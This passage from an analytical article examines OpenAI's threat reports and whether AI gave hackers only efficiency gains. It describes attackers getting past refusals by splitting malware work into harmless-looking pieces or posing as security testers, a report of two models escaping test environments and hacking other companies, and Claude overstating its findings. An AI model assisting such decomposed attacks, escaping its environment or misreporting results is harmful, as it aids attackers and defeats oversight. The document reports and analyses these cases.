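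The division was probably not strict. In the STORM-0817 case, a table of technical clues about the server uses the headings "acquiring assets" and "coordinating and planning", which are also two phases in Nimmo and Hutchins's model. The numbers also match if the count starts from zero. Either Nimmo worked on the most technical case in the report, or Flossman and his colleagues had adopted Nimmo's way of describing an operation.

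## The claim that AI gave attackers efficiency and no new capabilities

On 7 October 2025, OpenAI published the second report that names Flossman as an author. According to *‘Evolution, not revolution’*, he told reporters that in every case OpenAI had disrupted, attackers had got "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities" from ChatGPT. He also said that the company's safeguards had worked as intended, because the models refused clearly malicious requests.

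The two statements need different evidence, because a model could refuse every clearly malicious request and still be very useful to a hacker who asked for help in small, innocent-looking pieces. Even a model with no safeguards would give attackers no new capabilities if they could find the same help elsewhere.

Flossman concluded that "AI can help bad actors at the margins" without giving them anything fundamentally new. His conclusion was about AI in general, but his evidence came from one company's models. In his quoted remarks, he did not address what later models might do. Nimmo told reporters that attackers' use of AI was still "evolution, not revolution", but he added that in AI "evolution moves fast".

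The written version is more careful. Nimmo and colleagues "found no evidence" that attackers had used new tactics or that OpenAI's models had given them "novel offensive capabilities". Other companies' models could still have provided such capabilities, and attackers could have made gains that OpenAI had no way of seeing.

### The report and its authors

OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. That total includes scams and influence operations as well as hacking, and only three of the case studies in the October 2025 report are about hacking. It is unclear whether Flossman's "every case" meant all of the networks or only the latest ones.

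The report lists seven authors: Nimmo, Kimo Bumanglag, Flossman, Nathaniel Hartley, Lotus Ruan, Jack Stubbs and Albert Zhang. The web page on which Nimmo and colleagues introduced the report leaves out Ruan, apparently by mistake. CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news article on the findings, lists all seven, though its reporter probably took the names from the report.

The names after Nimmo's are in alphabetical order, so Flossman's third place doesn't show how much he contributed. As in 2024, the separate web page for one of the hacking cases, OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), credits only the company. No source assigns any of the three cases to Flossman.

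### The three hacking cases

The first group of accounts seemed to belong to Russian-speaking criminals, who had posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel. OpenAI thought one operator was managing several accounts. The operator was developing a remote-access trojan, a program that gives an attacker control of someone else's computer, along with tools for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency and for hiding from antivirus software.

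ChatGPT refused direct requests for malicious programs, so the operator asked for components and probably assembled them elsewhere. Many requests required deep knowledge of Windows. Others were routine tasks, such as generating passwords in bulk or automating job applications. The operator kept returning to the same code in different conversations, which suggests a serious project. Nimmo and colleagues found no evidence that ChatGPT had provided anything the operator could not have got from several public sources.

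Another set of accounts belonged to people who wrote in Korean and worked on malware and command-and-control software, drafted phishing emails about cryptocurrency, and experimented with fake CAPTCHA pages. Their activity overlapped with a campaign against South Korean diplomatic missions that the security company Trellix had described. The language, working hours and subjects fitted what researchers know of North Korean hackers, but OpenAI said it could not independently determine who was responsible. It also found no evidence that its models had produced the malware in Trellix's report.

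The third case involved Chinese-language accounts whose users were interested in Taiwan's semiconductor industry, American universities and think tanks, and groups critical of the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI considered these interests consistent with work for Chinese intelligence. It connected the accounts to a hacking group that the security companies Proofpoint and Volexity had already described. At least one ChatGPT account was registered with an email address reportedly also used to send phishing messages.

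These users generated short, polite emails in Chinese, English and Japanese that seemed to come from academics, companies or conference organisers. They often asked for small changes of tone or regional wording, but left implausible contact details in the signatures. In their programming work, they discussed the finer points of encrypting traffic between infected computers and their server, but then protected it with a single fixed key. Some of their code resembled malware that Volexity calls GOVERSHELL, so they were probably using ChatGPT to work on their main tool.

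The Chinese-language case is the best support for Flossman's description. The users wanted emails with fewer language errors and quicker fixes when code failed, and OpenAI saw nothing in the model's answers that went beyond well-documented techniques. But OpenAI inferred the efficiency gains from what the users asked for. It described the benefits as likely and published no measurement of the time users saved.

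The cases also provide little evidence about beginners. The Russian-speaking operator was clearly experienced, and OpenAI called the Chinese-language users "technically competent but unsophisticated". Help that adds little for such people might let someone with no training build malware for the first time. A comparison with public sources would miss that new capability if everything the person learned was already public.

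### Requests that look harmless

Nimmo and colleagues used the term "gray zone" for requests that could be innocent or abusive depending on who makes them and why. Their examples were translating a text, modifying code and creating a website. A programmer testing a product might need code that reads a browser's cookies, the small files that keep people logged in to websites, but a thief can use the same code to get into someone's accounts.

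If OpenAI refused all such requests, it would block a lot of ordinary work. Its investigators therefore look for patterns of behaviour across many conversations instead of judging each one separately. This can be difficult if attackers divide up the work. Most of the Korean-language accounts each seemed to concentrate on a single task, such as setting up a private network or converting a browser extension. That may have been how the team was organised, but it meant investigators could learn less from each account.

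The Russian-language case shows how much an attacker can get from requests that are not clearly malicious. ChatGPT refused to write a keylogger, a program that secretly records what someone types, but it wrote working code to extract saved logins from browsers and to monitor and replace text that a user had copied. Nimmo and colleagues argued that such code is not inherently malicious. This is true of many of the pieces, but the operator was using ChatGPT to develop most of the parts of a password-stealing program.

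Flossman's statement that the safeguards "worked as intended" is therefore accurate in a narrow sense. OpenAI designed them to refuse requests with no legitimate use, and by its account they did. A malware developer still got useful help until OpenAI closed the accounts. Outsiders can't check how consistently the models refused, because OpenAI did not publish the number of malicious requests or the share refused.

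Even a successful refusal may not stop an operation. OpenAI's February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, shortly before she became Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but about two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, with much the same themes.

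OpenAI then found matching posts online, almost all of which people had ignored. The refusal kept ChatGPT out of the planning but did not prevent the campaign, and OpenAI learned this only because the user came back. This was an influence operation, but a hacker whom ChatGPT refused to help could also go elsewhere, and OpenAI might never find out.

### What one company can see

Flossman's evidence came from accounts that OpenAI had detected, so, like Lookout's cases, it probably overrepresents careless attackers. It also leaves out attackers who used only another company's model or an open-weight model, which people can download and run on their own computers. When they do, there may be no company that can read their requests.

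The Chinese-language phishing group used ChatGPT to research a more automated system based on DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model. The system would have searched web pages for possible targets and written something likely to interest each of them. This was the most ambitious idea in the three hacking cases. OpenAI could not confirm whether the group had built the system or which model it had used. Scripps News wrote that the automation "would ultimately run on DeepSeek", which is more definite than OpenAI's report.

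As in 2024, OpenAI partly made up for these gaps with other organisations' findings. Trellix, Proofpoint and Volexity had seen phishing emails and malware that never passed through ChatGPT, and their reports helped OpenAI interpret what it could see. In the February 2026 report, OpenAI said that a lead from Meta had prompted its investigation of a Russian operation in Africa. The operator was also using Google's Gemini.

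Outside researchers have also corrected OpenAI. In 2024 Nimmo and Flossman placed a Russian operation called Stop News in category 3 of the Breakout Scale, largely because several British websites seemed to have formed partnerships with it. VIGINUM, a French government agency that investigates foreign online interference, and other researchers later showed that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had exploited technical flaws to add their content to the sites without the owners' knowledge. Nimmo and colleagues lowered the operation to category 2 in the October 2025 report.

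The three hacking cases are good evidence of what some attackers gained from ChatGPT in 2025, but they are a poor basis for estimating the most that any attacker gained from AI, because outside reports cannot cover attacks that nobody has noticed.

### When speed matters

Describing AI's benefit to attackers as efficiency rather than new capability can understate how much it helps them. A group with nobody who writes good Japanese can use AI to write fluent emails to people it would otherwise have needed a translator to deceive. OpenAI would count this as efficiency because translation services have long been available to the public, but the distinction hardly matters to the people who receive the emails.

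Scams show the effect of scale more clearly. One operation, probably based in Cambodia, invited Americans to WhatsApp groups where half a dozen people appeared to be discussing investments. The scammers had written the whole conversation and translated it from Chinese in a single block. Another Cambodian network, which OpenAI described in February 2026, used both human staff and a chatbot that posed as a dating agency's receptionist. The network's own records suggested it was dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not verify this. Romance scams are much older than AI, but the harm they do depends on how many people the scammers can talk to.

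However, speeding up a task helps attackers only if that task was holding them back. In February 2026 OpenAI traced six social media posts to a single request by a user linked to Rybar, a Russian network. The most popular post got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular got 57 views on an account with 827. The size of the audience therefore probably mattered much more than the AI-written text. Nimmo and colleagues found that a Chinese influence operation had used ChatGPT for research much as others use a search engine. They thought this gave it "greater convenience, but not necessarily a greater capability".

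Defenders and potential victims also benefit. OpenAI estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to carry them out, but did not explain how it had counted. The comparison is a poor measure of harm, because a scammer can send one generated message to thousands of people, while someone checking a suspicious text usually protects only themselves.

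### Evidence since October 2025

The most serious challenge to Flossman's general conclusion came five weeks later, in November 2025, from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. By Anthropic's estimate, the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. The attackers had told Claude it was carrying out security tests for a legitimate company, and had divided the attack into tasks that looked harmless on their own.

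Anthropic had detected this campaign in mid-September, about three weeks before Flossman spoke. The campaign does not contradict what he said about OpenAI's cases, but it shows how much can be missing from one company's evidence. Whether it gave the attackers a new capability depends on how "new capability" is defined. They relied mostly on existing hacking tools, and Claude sometimes claimed to have found things that it hadn't. Still, tools without AI could not have run so much of an attack with so little supervision, which seems like more than marginal help.

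OpenAI soon warned of larger changes. In December 2025 it said that its coming models were likely to pose a "high" cybersecurity risk, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*. "High" is the company's second-highest risk level, below "critical", the level at which it considers a model unsafe to release. OpenAI based the warning partly on capture-the-flag exercises, in which contestants break into deliberately vulnerable systems to find hidden text. GPT-5 scored 27 percent in August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent in November.

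Fouad Matin of OpenAI told Axios that the main reason for concern was the models' ability to work for long periods on their own. He also thought that a well-defended organisation would easily catch the repetitive attacks this made possible. A high score in an exercise does not show that a criminal could get the same help from a public model, which has safeguards, or use that help against a company that is watching for intruders.

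Later evidence of what models can do is stronger. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group OpenAI started with other leading AI companies, concluded that AI agents could find previously unknown vulnerabilities on their own, which it described as continuing a long-term trend rather than a sudden jump. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped their test environments and hacked into other companies through previously unknown flaws, as Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported.

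OpenAI's public statements about attackers have changed too. *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), a policy paper OpenAI published in April, describes malicious actors as using AI to "scale attacks, lower barriers to entry, and increase sophistication". Scaling attacks is compatible with Flossman's account. Lower barriers would mean that AI was helping people who could not have carried out such attacks before, and greater sophistication would mean that it was doing more than saving time. However, the paper argues for wider use of AI in defence, and its general statement is weaker evidence than a documented investigation. In August Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, predicted that AI-driven cyberattacks would become routine, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Exec Tells People to Expect Routine AI-Driven Cyberattacks* (2026).

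OpenAI's threat reports from 2026 do little to settle the matter because they mostly deal with other kinds of abuse. The February report covers scams, influence operations and a suspected attempt to recruit American officials and analysts. In June, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described two Chinese campaigns. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* followed in August, and in October *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described one Russian and one Iranian influence operation.

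These later influence cases mostly fit the pattern Flossman described. The Russian operators in the October report ran a fake research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents. But Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of the centre's published work was original research by local employees who apparently did not know whom they were working for.

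None of these four reports focuses on malware development of the kind seen in the October 2025 cases. Hackers may have moved to other models, or OpenAI may have chosen to publish less about such cases. Flossman seems to have said nothing more in public about the question, so it is unclear whether he would still call the gains incremental.
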